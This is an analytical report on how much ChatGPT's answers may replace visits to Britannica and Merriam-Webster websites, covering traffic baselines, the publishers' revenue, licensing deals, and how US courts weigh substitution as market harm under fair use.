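Most ChatGPT messages do not replace a visit to an encyclopedia. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues from OpenAI and several universities, used software to sort a large sample of messages by topic. Seeking information accounted for 24 percent of messages in July 2025, up from 14 percent a year earlier. The other large categories were writing and practical guidance.

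These categories are only a rough guide to substitution. "Seeking information" includes questions about products and recipes, which a reference publisher would rarely have answered. But tutoring falls under practical guidance, and a student who asks ChatGPT to explain photosynthesis might once have read an encyclopedia article.

Even if very few of these messages replaced a visit to the publishers' websites, the loss could matter, because ChatGPT is so much larger than those sites. Its users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues, and about 4.3 billion of those, or 24 percent, were seeking information. Britannica's websites had about 46 million sessions a week in 2024. If one in 10,000 of the information-seeking messages replaced a visit, the weekly loss would equal about 1 percent of those sessions. At one in 1,000 it would be 9 percent,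 and at one in 100 it would be 94 percent. Nobody has measured this fraction, and OpenAI and the publishers could each choose a plausible-sounding value that supported their case.

### How the comparison changes the answer

Suppose a dictionary website had 100 million visits in the year before ChatGPT's release and 80 million in the third year after it. The loss that someone attributes to ChatGPT depends on what they think would have happened otherwise:

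| Assumed trend without ChatGPT | Expected visits in year three | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 5% a year | 115.8 million | 35.8 million |
| No change | 100 million | 20 million |
| Decline of 5% a year | 85.7 million | 5.7 million |
| Decline of 8% a year | 77.9 million | None |

The recorded traffic is the same in every row. The apparent loss also includes the effects of any other changes after the release that were not part of the earlier trend. If Google's AI summaries reduced the site's traffic by 4 million visits, ChatGPT could account for at most 16 million lost visits in the second row and 1.7 million in the third.

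News traffic shows how the choice of baseline affects the measured loss. In July 2026, the ten biggest US news brands had 18 percent fewer visits than the same sites had in July 2023, but 32 percent fewer than in July 2024, according to Press Gazette. Traffic must therefore have risen by about a fifth between those two earlier summers, although ChatGPT was already popular. July 2024 was an exceptional month for news, with the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race, so using it as the baseline makes the loss look larger.

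Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, show that US traffic to top news sites fell 30 percent, from a peak of about 68 million visits in November 2024, the month of the election, to 47.6 million in August 2026. Comparisons of full years can show a smaller decline. In *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026), Chartbeat reports that average weekly page views across its network of publishers fell 5.89 percent from 2024 to 2025, which it calls normal after a year full of elections.

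Traffic to reference works depends less on elections, but it rises when students are in term, so comparing May with August would be misleading. Merriam-Webster also bought the word game Quordle in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, and moved it to its website. Players could have raised the site's total visits even if fewer people looked up words.

### Other causes of a decline

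Google already answered many dictionary questions before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. It displays definitions from Oxford's dictionaries above its search results, so a person searching for the meaning of "plagiarize" may never visit Merriam-Webster's site. If this was already reducing the site's traffic, the trend before ChatGPT's release would include some of the effect. A later change in Google's ranking could reduce visits further even if chatbot use stayed the same.

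Clarkson-Bennett (2026) argues in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* that AI is not the root cause of publishers' problems, because the number of people typing in a publisher's address or searching for it by name was already falling. The argument is probably stronger for newspapers, which people read daily out of habit, than for a dictionary that people find by searching for a word.

*Visits To The Top Million Websites Fell 12%, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that total visits fell 12 percent from an earlier peak, but visits to sites outside the top 100 barely changed. Britannica's estimated rank is far outside the top 100, so a general decline in web use would be a less convincing explanation for a large fall in its traffic.

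Britannica also blames Perplexity for lost traffic, and the same lost visit can't be attributed in full to both companies. ChatGPT probably had the larger effect, since it had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, while the Perplexity complaint cites an estimate of 22 million active Perplexity users in the first half of that year.

### Data that would isolate ChatGPT's effect

The publishers could start with their own records, counting visits to each page from at least 2019 and applying the same bot filter to every year. They could then compare definitions and factual articles, which ChatGPT can replace, with games and quizzes, which it mostly can't. If definition pages lost visits while games held steady, that would suggest answer engines were the cause, but it wouldn't show whether the visits were lost to ChatGPT or Google.

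Google Search Console, a service for website owners, could help show whether a site lost visits to Google's own answers or to chatbots. It reports how often a site appeared in search results and how often people clicked. If a dictionary's page for "plagiarize" appears in as many searches as before, at the same position, but clicks fall by half, Google's own answer is the more likely cause. If people search for the word less often but click at the same rate, they may have taken the question to ChatGPT or another chatbot, or stopped asking.

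The publishers could also compare their traffic during a ChatGPT outage with traffic in the same hours of other weeks. A jump in visits would be strong evidence that people use ChatGPT instead of the publishers' sites, since Google's summaries and people's general habits do not change within a few hours. The increase would probably underestimate the effect, because some users would wait for ChatGPT to return or switch to a competitor.

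Records of individual people's browsing would be better still. Researchers could count the same people's visits to the two websites before and after they began using ChatGPT, and compare the change with that among similar people who never used it. The comparison would have to account for other differences between the groups, since new users may, for example, have just started university.

OpenAI could run the most informative experiment by giving some randomly chosen users links instead of answers when they ask about words or encyclopedia topics. With users' permission, researchers could then compare how often these users and those who still received answers visited britannica.com and merriam-webster.com. The difference would measure how many visits ChatGPT's answers replace.

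A third group would receive ordinary answers from a system that had neither trained on the publishers' text nor retrieved it. This would be harder to arrange, because OpenAI would have to train another model. But if that group visited the two websites no more often than ordinary ChatGPT users, the alleged copying would have made little difference to the publishers' traffic. The lost visits would be due to ChatGPT's general ability to answer questions, which it could have learned from Wikipedia and other sources.

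## Why lost visits matter to dictionary and encyclopedia publishers

The harm from a lost visit depends on what the visit would have earned. Britannica's websites had about 2.4 billion sessions in 2024. In January 2025 the company was on course for annual revenue of roughly $200 million, according to The Star's *Britannica's bold 21st century rewrite* (2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* article. Even if all of that revenue had come from the websites, each session would have earned only about eight cents. The real figure must be lower, because Britannica also sells to schools and libraries. The company therefore needs a great many visits to earn much from its websites.

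### The economics of a look-up

A person who looks up a word usually has one question that a single sentence can answer. In *‘Dad bod’ and ‘rizz’ are part of rare Merriam-Webster addition*, an Associated Press report on Merriam-Webster's newest print dictionary, Italie (2025) explains that "petrichor" is a pleasant odor after rain that follows a warm, dry period. Most readers who had wondered about the word would not need to look it up after reading that.

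A summary is a poorer substitute for a novel than for a dictionary definition. A plot summary can reveal the murderer, but people buy the book for the suspense and the prose. A news investigation falls in between. Its main finding may fit in one sentence, but a reader who wants to judge that finding needs the documents and interviews behind it. With an encyclopedia, it depends on the question. Someone looking up the year of the Hamilton-Burr duel needs only four digits, while a student writing about tourism may want several pages.

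The publisher earns money when a reader visits its site. Stefan Fatsis, a journalist who drafted about 90 definitions at Merriam-Webster while researching his book *Unabridged*, calls Merriam-Webster.com the company's "free, ad-driven revenue engine" in *Is This the End of the Dictionary?* (2025). If ChatGPT supplies a definition in place of the site, Merriam-Webster earns nothing from that lookup and saves almost nothing, because a definition costs the same to write whether one person reads it or a million do.

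Assume that a visit earns two cents and an editor costs $100,000 a year. Five million visits then pay for one editor. Merriam-Webster's website gets about a billion visits a year, so losing 5 percent of them would remove the income that pays for ten editors. That would be a large share of the staff, since the company had about 40 full-time editorial employees around 2015, according to WNYC's *The Changing Definition of a Dictionary*.

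Editors also learn from visits what readers want to know. Early in the pandemic, people searched Merriam-Webster's site for "COVID" before the dictionary had an entry for it. Fatsis told *The Pennsylvania Gazette* that the editors added the word and related terms in 34 days, and that their previous record was two years, for "AIDS". If people take such questions to ChatGPT, the record of what they asked goes to OpenAI instead of the dictionary's editors.

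### How the two companies earn money

Britannica's chief executive, Jorge Cauz, expected revenue to approach $100 million in 2022, according to PYMNTS's *Encyclopaedia Britannica Considering June IPO, $1 Billion Valuation*. The expected doubling by 2025 therefore came during ChatGPT's first two years. Cauz also put the "pro forma" profit margin, which includes the company's own adjustments, at about 45 percent. Italie reports that Merriam-Webster's revenue grew by nearly 500 percent in the ten years to 2025, driven by its online dictionary, thesaurus, apps and word games.

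These totals do not separate the income that depends on web visits from the income that doesn't. The available figures are patchy:

| Source of income | Reported size | Dependence on visits to the free websites |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | No figure | Direct, since advertisers pay to reach visitors |
| Consumer subscriptions | No recent figure | Strong, since visitors see the offer on free pages |
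| Schools and libraries | About 85% of Britannica's revenue in 2012 | Indirect, since institutions pay for access |
| Print | 1.5 million Merriam-Webster dictionaries a year, a small fraction of its revenue | Weak |
| AI software | No figure | None |
| Licensing of content | No figure | Weak |

Advertising is the source of income most exposed to lost visits. Dictionary.com, Merriam-Webster's main American rival, relied entirely on advertising, according to a marketing article by Google, which supplied the advertising system. Merriam-Webster has other income, but it has also added games to bring people back every day.

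Consumer subscriptions depend on visits too, because few people would pay for a dictionary they had never used. YipitData's *45.5% of Merriam-Webster Premium Subscribers Also Paid for AI* draws on emailed receipts from a US panel that included 517 Premium subscribers. Between January 2024 and August 2026, 45.5 percent of those subscribers also paid for ChatGPT or another AI product, compared with 12.4 percent of the whole panel. So paying for AI does not rule out paying for a dictionary. But people who buy one online subscription may be more likely to buy others, and the comparison does not measure how many subscribers cancelled after they started using a chatbot.

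Britannica told *The New York Times* in 2012 that curriculum products brought in about 85 percent of its revenue and website subscriptions most of the rest. Those shares may be quite different now, since Merriam-Webster's online business has grown so much. Schools and libraries remain important customers, though. In their complaint in *Encyclopædia Britannica, Inc., and Merriam-Webster, Inc. v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025), the publishers say that 150 million students use Britannica's services and that a partnership with the New York Public Library gives more than three million students access.

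A library that buys a year's access to Britannica pays the same amount however many articles its students open. This protects Britannica from a sudden fall in use, but perhaps not from a lasting one. If students use ChatGPT for background reading instead of the encyclopedia, the library may not renew.

Print sales barely depend on the websites but are too small to replace advertising revenue. US dictionary sales fell 9 percent in the year to early September 2025, although Merriam-Webster said its own retail sales had held steady. The company's *Collegiate Dictionary* once spent 155 consecutive weeks on the *Times* best-seller list, according to Slashdot's *Is the Dictionary Done For?*, a summary of a *New Yorker* review of Fatsis's book. Merriam-Webster's president, Greg Barlow, now says print is "not at all important" to growth and profit.

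Britannica also makes money from AI. It sells software for customer service chatbots and has built a chatbot that answers from its own encyclopedia. Growth in this business or in school sales could hide a loss elsewhere. If total revenue rose from $100 million to $200 million while advertising income fell from $40 million to $30 million, the group would look healthy despite losing a quarter of its advertising income. OpenAI can use Britannica's growth to question the claim of harm, but only separate figures for each business would show whether there was a loss.

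### Earlier substitutes

For most of its history, Britannica sold sets of books to households. Microsoft's *Encarta*, a CD-ROM encyclopedia released in 1993, cost far less than a printed set and came free with many home computers. Wikipedia, launched in 2001, was free to everyone. A 2005 study found Wikipedia fairly close to Britannica in accuracy, though Britannica disputed this. Britannica announced the end of its print edition in 2012. The last version had 32 volumes and cost nearly $1,400.

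By then Britannica had moved into websites and educational software. This kept it in business, but its free websites depended on search engines for readers. Those readers, who each brought in a few cents, had replaced customers who paid once for a whole encyclopedia.

Dictionary publishers faced a similar problem when Google began showing licensed definitions, almost 20 years ago by Fatsis's account. A dictionary website could undercut a printed book, but it couldn't undercut a free definition that readers could see without clicking.

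Britannica's survival alongside Wikipedia is the best evidence that it can withstand a free rival, but ChatGPT competes differently. It can answer readers' questions without sending them through search results, where Britannica can appear beside Wikipedia. It also allegedly uses Britannica's text, whereas Wikipedia's volunteers write their own articles.

### The cost of definitions and the recent cuts

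To define a new word, a lexicographer searches databases for dozens of examples of its use and then writes a short description that fits them, as Fatsis explains in Washingtonian's *An Engaging New Book Looks at the Dictionary*. Most of the 90 or so definitions he drafted never made it into the dictionary. Grant Barrett, who led work on new words at Dictionary.com, told Fatsis that "people are expensive, and the output is low."

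Fatsis estimates that the United States had about 200 full-time commercial lexicographers twenty years ago and has fewer than 50 now. Slashdot's summary of the *New Yorker* review gives his estimate as "probably closer to thirty". ChatGPT cannot have caused most of that decline, because several large dictionaries had stopped or nearly stopped work before its release. Random House stopped making dictionaries in 2001, and the last edition of *Webster's New World* appeared in 2014.

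Soon after Fatsis arrived at Merriam-Webster in 2015, changes to Google's algorithms pushed the publisher's pages down the search results. Page views fell, and Britannica ordered cuts. Merriam-Webster laid off more than a dozen people and abandoned the revision of its unabridged dictionary, a 465,000-word work from 1961 that it had planned to update over decades.

The cuts went deeper at Dictionary.com. The mortgage company Rock Holdings bought it in 2018 and hired three experienced lexicographers in 2023 to modernize entries, some of which were more than a century old. But Google's definition boxes had already helped cut traffic by about 40 percent, according to Fatsis, and the pandemic had reduced advertising income. The site tried to make up the lost income with more advertisements, which made it less pleasant to use.

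Rock Holdings sold Dictionary.com in April 2024 to IXL Learning, an educational technology company. Within a month IXL had laid off all the full-time lexicographers. IXL counters that it brought in its own lexicographers and now has a larger staff than when it bought the site. EdWeek Market Brief's *K-12 Dealmaking* reports that Dictionary.com and its sister site Thesaurus.com handled more than 1.8 billion word searches a year at the time of the sale. Dictionary.com had reportedly handled more than 5 billion in the mid-2010s, although the two figures may count searches differently.

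The owner sold the dictionary partly because it had lost traffic, but also because rising interest rates had hurt the owner's mortgage business, which lost nearly $400 million. The dictionary was easy to give up because it was unrelated to mortgages.

### The downward-spiral argument

The publishers argue that such losses compound. In a passage Angelo quotes from the complaint against OpenAI, they claim that lower revenue means less spending on content, "spawning even less content of even poorer quality and even less revenue". They used the same passage against Perplexity six months earlier. It is a general prediction about answer engines, not based on any measurement of ChatGPT's effect.

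The history of the dictionary trade supports the first half of the prediction, that lost revenue leads to cuts. Merriam-Webster's case especially helps the publishers because the company was still profitable when Britannica ordered the layoffs. Britannica's 45 percent margin therefore doesn't guarantee that the editors' jobs are safe. With revenue of $200 million, Britannica would make about $90 million in profit and could absorb a $20 million loss of advertising without dismissing anyone, but an owner may still cut work that no longer pays for itself.

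There is less support for the second half of the argument, that poorer content leads to lower revenue. Dictionary.com was among the 500 most visited websites in 2018, when parts of its text dated from the 19th century. Its new lexicographers improved the entries but still lost their jobs. Merriam-Webster recovered from its own crisis without restarting its revision of the unabridged dictionary. Fatsis credits Britannica's investment in handling Google's algorithms and mentions the new games, both of which bring in visitors without improving the definitions.

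Barlow thinks readers value the source of a definition. Kelley (2026) recounts in *Can the Dictionary Keep Up?* that he told the radio programme *Marketplace* that AI "tries to figure out what the definition is" while Merriam-Webster's editors write it. Fatsis is more pessimistic and writes that most people don't care, or can't tell, whether a definition comes from an expert. If he is right, a dictionary's quality could decline for years before its advertising income fell.

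Schools and libraries are probably more demanding, since they pay for material that somebody has checked. A more plausible version of the spiral is therefore that ChatGPT reduces advertising income, Britannica employs fewer editors, and the encyclopedia slowly becomes harder to sell to schools. This could take many years, because an article on the French Revolution stays useful long after its editor has left. It would happen faster for new words and current events.

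AI may also make reference works cheaper to produce. Britannica already uses it to create, fact-check and translate content, The Star reports, so lower spending would not necessarily reduce quality by the same amount. Fatsis says that ChatGPT can write "pretty good definitions", though he warns against relying on Google's AI answers. If dictionaries stopped defining new words, a chatbot that defined them well would reduce the loss to the public, but it would not add to the dictionaries' revenue.

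The publishers' own public statements do not describe a downward spiral. In January 2025, two years after ChatGPT's release, Cauz said that Britannica had more users than ever. Barlow explained why AI did not worry him much in Marketplace's *Artificial intelligence versus actual intelligence* (2025). That interview took place in October, seven weeks after his company sued Perplexity. Nine days before the suit against OpenAI, Kelley wrote in a review of Fatsis's book that the dictionary was "on pretty solid ground".

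These remarks are weak evidence of how much traffic the websites have lost, though OpenAI's lawyers would surely quote them. Britannica was considering going public when Cauz spoke, and Barlow was promoting a new dictionary, so both had reason to sound confident. In court, the publishers have reason to emphasize their losses. Growth over ten years is also compatible with recent trouble. A company whose revenue rose 29 percent a year for seven years and then stopped growing would still report an increase of nearly 500 percent over the decade.

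### The licensing talks and comparable deals

A licence could replace some of the income from lost visits. Britannica's terms of use forbid using its content to develop or train AI without permission, and include a form for requesting it. The publishers say they approached OpenAI and had a first discussion in November 2024. According to the complaint, as Courthouse News quotes it, an OpenAI representative then "rebuffed" them, and the company "never seriously pursued" a licence. OpenAI's public statement does not address this account. The press reports do not include a licence price or a reason for the refusal.

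The publishers also say that OpenAI signed deals with "other similar publishers", but they name none in the passages quoted in the press. Most of the deals OpenAI had announced by then were with news organizations, including the Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp. The partner most like a reference publisher was probably Dotdash Meredith, which signed in May 2024 and owned Investopedia, a website that explains financial terms.

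An AI company has a stronger reason to keep paying for news than for definitions. Today's news is not in a model's training data, so the developer needs a new supply every day. The meaning of "plagiarize" hardly changes, so a model that has learned it can keep defining the word indefinitely. Merriam-Webster does have new definitions to sell, but the more than 5,000 words added to its latest *Collegiate* are a small part of the dictionary.

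Google's licence from Oxford is the closest precedent for a dictionary publisher. It shows that a technology company will pay for definitions, but also why Merriam-Webster may have little bargaining power. Google needed only one good dictionary for its answer boxes. Oxford received the fee, and the other dictionaries lost visits. OpenAI might likewise license only one dictionary, choosing the cheapest, or use Wiktionary, which is free and written by volunteers.

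Wiley, which publishes scientific books and journals, has made several AI deals that Britannica and Merriam-Webster cite in their suit against Perplexity. In May 2025 it announced one with Amazon to supply scientific content to AI agents and another with Perplexity. These deals are closer to reference publishing than newspaper deals are, but specialist research is harder to replace than a general encyclopedia article. Even text that anyone may copy for free can earn money if a buyer wants a dependable supply. Google has paid the Wikimedia Foundation since 2022 for a service that delivers Wikipedia's content in a convenient form.

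Recent deals with news publishers suggest possible licensing terms. The Next Web reports that in March 2026 News Corp agreed a licence with Meta worth up to $50 million a year, and that the British publisher Reach agreed one with Amazon that pays by use. Payment by use might suit a dictionary. If one ChatGPT answer in ten replaced a visit worth two cents, a fee of 0.2 cents per answer would make up the loss. News Corp's $50 million is a poor guide to what Britannica could charge, because it is about a quarter of Britannica's entire revenue.

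The AI company Perplexity contacted Britannica and Merriam-Webster about a partnership in May 2025, but they did not accept. The companies spoke on 9 May, the day after Perplexity announced its deal with Wiley, and the publishers say they learned nothing material about terms on the call. Perplexity then repeatedly asked them to sign a non-disclosure agreement before further talks, and neither did. They objected to Perplexity's revenue-sharing programme as an attempt to dictate the price of material it had already taken.

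A publisher has to be able to withhold its content to negotiate well. The publishers' complaint against Perplexity cites a Cloudflare report that presented OpenAI as a good example of following websites' instructions to crawlers. If OpenAI does follow them, Britannica can stop ChatGPT from fetching its new articles for answers and offer access for a fee. But these instructions cannot remove what a model has already learned, so an AI company that trained on the encyclopedia years ago has less reason to pay for it now.

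## How courts weigh substitution as market harm

Britannica's lost income helps its case only if the law counts the loss as market harm. Under the fourth fair use factor, judges weigh the effect of the copying on "the potential market for or value of the ...", including what would happen if similar copying became widespread. The harm that counts is substitution, when people use the copy in place of the original. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court explained that copyright offers no remedy when a parody kills demand for a song by ridiculing it, much as a harsh review can close a play.

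For a reference publisher, the main dispute is over readers who wanted only a fact. If ChatGPT tells someone the year of the Hamilton-Burr duel, Britannica may lose a visit, but copyright doesn't protect that date.

### Substitution in the Second Circuit

*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) is the closest decision on this point from the Second Circuit, whose precedents bind Judge Stein. Google had scanned more than 20 million books without permission so that people could search them. It showed each searcher a few "snippets", usually an eighth of a page each. The authors objected that a snippet might give a reader all they needed from a book.

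The court agreed that snippets could lead to some lost sales. Its example was a student who needs the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, finds it in a snippet from a biography, and no longer needs the book. But the biographer's copyright does not cover the year, so that lost sale did not count as market harm. The court also required a "meaningful or significant effect" on the market, and snippets were too short and scattered to replace a book. Even with great effort, the authors' side had pieced together no more than 16 percent of one.

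That reasoning covers a great many ChatGPT answers, and OpenAI relies on it heavily. But Merriam-Webster can point out that ChatGPT gives users the kind of text that Google held back in the Google Books case. Google had switched snippets off for dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems, because a single snippet could satisfy the reader. The court never decided whether showing dictionary definitions would have been unlawful.

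Substitution did matter in *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018). TVEyes recorded television broadcasts around the clock and let business clients search the transcripts and watch clips of up to ten minutes for $500 a month. The Second Circuit found the clips somewhat transformative but still ruled for Fox, because clients were paying TVEyes for access to Fox's programmes and Fox received nothing. TVEyes argued that news is factual, but the court answered that this does not let others copy and redistribute the reports.

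In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), publishers sued a nonprofit that scanned printed books and lent the digital copies for free. The Archive's experts found no sign that the lending reduced the publishers' sales or library loans. The publishers had no statistics of their own, but the Second Circuit found the experts unpersuasive and ruled for the publishers. It reasoned that a free copy of a whole book competes with the paid ebook, and it required the Archive to prove that there was no harm. By the same logic, Britannica may not need a traffic study to show harm from an answer that reproduces most of an article, though the inference is much weaker for an answer that paraphrases the article.

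A more recent Second Circuit decision, *Romanova v. Amilus* (2025), concerned a website's use of a photograph. In *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb expects the court's discussion of fair use to guide Judge Stein. On market harm, the court emphasized whether the new use makes the original's protected expression available to the public.

### Which lost visits would count

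Suppose 1,000 people ask ChatGPT about the history of tourism. If ChatGPT could not answer, 300 of them would open Britannica's article. If it gave them the facts in new words, 40 would open the article, and if it copied four paragraphs of the article, 30 would. Comparing the copied answers with no answer would show 270 lost visits, but the copied wording would have caused only 10 of them.

OpenAI would argue for ten. It cites an earlier Second Circuit case, *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004), which held that the relevant effect is that of the copied expression, "not the effect of defendants' work as a whole". The publishers could reply that the "use" in dispute includes copying the article for training or retrieval, and that all 270 losses result from that use if ChatGPT needed the article to answer. That argument fails if ChatGPT could have answered equally well from Wikipedia. Much of the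 disagreement over AI and market harm is about whether to count the effect of the copied words or the effect of the product.

### The 2025 rulings on training with books

Within days of each other in June 2025, two federal judges in California reached different views on market harm in cases about using books to train AI models. Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which concerned Anthropic's Claude models, and Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which concerned Meta's Llama.

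| Question | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|
| Copied output | The authors did not allege that any reached users | Experts could extract only about 50 words of any book |
| Market dilution | Does not count | Can count, but the authors had too little evidence |
| Lost fees for training licences | Do not count | Do not count |
| Training on the books | Fair use | Fair use on the evidence presented |

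Neither ruling establishes how courts should treat a model that gives readers long copied passages. Alsup wrote that the authors would have had a different case if users had received infringing text. Britannica alleges such output, so OpenAI can't simply apply the result in *Bartz* to all of Britannica's claims.

Market dilution is the theory that AI-generated works can harm the market for human-written ones by sheer quantity, even if none of them copies a protected passage. Alsup compared this with teaching schoolchildren to write well, which might also lead to many competing works. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, in the Northern District of California, Chhabria called the comparison "inapt" because one person with a language model can produce countless works in a tiny fraction of the time. He accepted that training is transformative but warned that the resulting product may "severely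 harm the market for the works being copied".

In one of Chhabria's examples, a model trained on biographies could produce endless new ones, and lesser-known books about Lyndon Johnson might lose readers even if Robert Caro's did not. An encyclopedia seems at least as vulnerable, since its readers mostly care more about reliability than about who wrote it. If a court accepted dilution as a market harm, Britannica could include visits lost to answers that copy none of its wording.

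The theory has weak legal support, however. Meta won the case, so Chhabria's discussion of dilution was not necessary to the result and is not binding. Sag, a copyright scholar who opposes the theory, adds that Chhabria offered it without briefing from the parties. The theory is also hard to reconcile with the Roosevelt example, at least where a reader gets only facts from ChatGPT.

*Training on Trial* (2026) explains that the judges also disagreed about pirated books. Alsup treated Anthropic's pirated copies as infringing, which led to one of the largest settlements in US copyright history, while Chhabria did not consider the source of the books decisive. Their disagreement matters less to Britannica, which accuses OpenAI of scraping web pages that anyone could open.

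### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit Court of Appeals ruled against Ross Intelligence, a legal research company that had shut down in 2021. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) calls it the first ruling of its kind by a US appeals court. The copied material was closer to a reference work than the novels in the other cases were.

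Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Westlaw prints headnotes, short summaries of the points of law, above each court opinion. Ross wanted to build a search engine that would answer a lawyer's question with passages from the opinions, which anyone may copy.

To train its software, Ross hired a contractor that wrote about 25,000 memos, according to the court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers turned thousands of headnotes into questions, and the "great" answer was usually the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. So Ross's software learned from the Westlaw editors' work, but its users never saw a headnote.

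The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the court opinions. He concluded that no reasonable juror could deny the copying of 2,243 of them. He had earlier left market harm to a jury, but in February 2025 he decided the issue himself, in Thomson Reuters' favor. The Third Circuit agreed that the headnotes were original and that Ross's use was not fair.

*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on AI governance, reports that the appeals court found the headnotes original because the editors used enough creativity in deciding which points of law mattered and how to word them. The court did not decide whether a headnote that repeats a judge's exact words would be original, since none of the 2,243 headnotes did so.

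Ross argued that its purpose differed from Westlaw's because it had used the headnotes only inside its training process. The court replied that both companies used them to help people find relevant law, so Ross's use was "minimally transformative, at best". It distinguished *Authors Guild v. Google* because Google's search tool could lead readers to buy the books, whereas Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. Ross also compared itself to programmers who had to copy software to make their products compatible with it. But Ross could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions, and the court held that ease, unlike necessity, does not justify copying.

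The factual nature of the headnotes slightly favoured Ross. Ross said it had copied only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That is about 22,000, ten times the number in the ruling, so Ross was presumably counting every headnote it was accused of using. The court answered that each headnote was a complete work and that Ross had taken more than it needed. Bibas had decided the factor on the amount copied for Ross.

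Market harm was easy to find in Thomson Reuters v. Ross because Ross had advertised its service against Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would serve as a substitute, and some law firms had switched. Britannica would have to separate ChatGPT's effect from Google's and from a general decline in web traffic, which Thomson Reuters did not have to do with Ross's.

### How far *Ross* helps Britannica

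The ruling on originality helps Merriam-Webster, whose lexicographers make choices much like those of Westlaw's editors. If each headnote is a complete work, Merriam-Webster can argue that each definition is one too. ChatGPT would then have allegedly taken a whole work, the definition of "plagiarize", rather than a tiny part of a dictionary. But an 800-character headnote has room for well over a hundred words, and a twenty-word definition leaves its writer fewer choices. Critics also think the court protected too much. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), by Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad access to published work, argues that the judges got the merger doctrine wrong.

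*Ross* also weakens the idea that training is harmless if users never see the copied text. The Third Circuit looked at the product that Ross trained and the market it entered. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) sides with copyright owners and thinks the analysis threatens companies such as OpenAI.

The two cases differ greatly, though. The court noted that Ross's system "was not a generative AI", meaning it returned passages from existing opinions and created no new expression. ChatGPT writes new text, which gives OpenAI a better claim to a transformative purpose. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, adds that Ross competed more directly with the company it copied from. People can use ChatGPT in place of a dictionary, but they also use it to write code and plan holidays, and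 OpenAI did not build it to replace Merriam-Webster.

Judge Stein, in New York, does not have to follow the Third Circuit's decision in *Ross*, because federal appeals courts bind only the trial courts in their own regions. He may find its reasoning persuasive, but he would have to follow *Authors Guild v. Google* if the two conflicted. *Ross* does bind the Delaware court where Britannica sued Anthropic on 4 December 2026, because Delaware is in the Third Circuit. Britannica may have chosen that court for this reason, although it was also an obvious place to sue because Anthropic is a Delaware corporation.

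### Lost licence fees

If a court counted the fee that OpenAI did not pay Britannica as harm, the publishers would not have to prove that they lost any visits. Counting unpaid fees is circular, however, because everyone who copies without permission has failed to pay a fee, and market harm would then favour the copyright owner in every case. Alsup and Chhabria both used this kind of reasoning when they refused to count unpaid fees for training as harm.

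The Second Circuit is more receptive to counting lost licensing fees as market harm. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), it ruled against an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers already had a workable system for selling permission. The court counted only fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Bibas applied a similar idea in *Ross*, where he found an obvious potential market in "data to train legal AIs" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *AI training, copyright infringement and fair use*).

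Britannica can cite OpenAI's deals with other publishers as evidence that a licensing market exists. OpenAI could reply that those deals may have covered fresh news, display rights or technical access, and so would be weak evidence of the price of training on old encyclopedia articles. Britannica's argument fits retrieval better, because Amazon and Perplexity have both agreed deals with Wiley that supply content to AI products.

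### The arguments before Judge Stein

Britannica's suit is on hold, but the older cases raise the same questions. In its motion against the news publishers, OpenAI treats training separately from Browse, its name for ChatGPT's web retrieval. OpenAI does not ask Judge Stein to compare particular answers with particular articles, a comparison it says would need a separate analysis.

On training, OpenAI argues that its models draw on patterns and facts and rarely repeat text. The news publishers' experts ran more than 250 million prompts, using special configurations that ordinary users do not have. By OpenAI's account, the experts extracted parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works in the suit, and on average under 4.4 percent of each of those works. OpenAI contrasts this with the 16 percent in the Google case, but the comparison favors OpenAI because 4.4 percent is an average and 16 percent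 was a maximum. The comparison would also mean little for a dictionary definition, which ChatGPT can return whole.

OpenAI also cites a traffic study by its paid expert, the economist Avi Goldfarb. He used data on individual users to test whether people visited the news publishers' websites less after they started using ChatGPT, and found no effect. He had too little individual data for The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, so he used the sites' total traffic instead. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticized his work but did no such analysis themselves. It also says *The New York Times* has record numbers of subscribers.

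This is the right type of data for the question, and a similar result for Britannica would hurt its case. But newspapers depend on current events. OpenAI stresses that more than 95 percent of the *Times* works were published before November 2015 and two-thirds before 1981, so they hardly compete with current news. A dictionary definition from 1981, however, may still be the one its publisher sells.

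The *Times* argues that OpenAI's products substitute for its journalism. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that the newspaper wants Judge Stein to rely on the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit rather than on the recent trial court rulings. That would reduce the weight of *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, which would mostly help the publishers, but OpenAI could still rely on *Authors Guild v. Google*. In the book authors' case, the Authors Guild (2026) and its co-plaintiffs also argue that downloading books from pirate sites itself harms the market for those books, an argument Britannica lacks.

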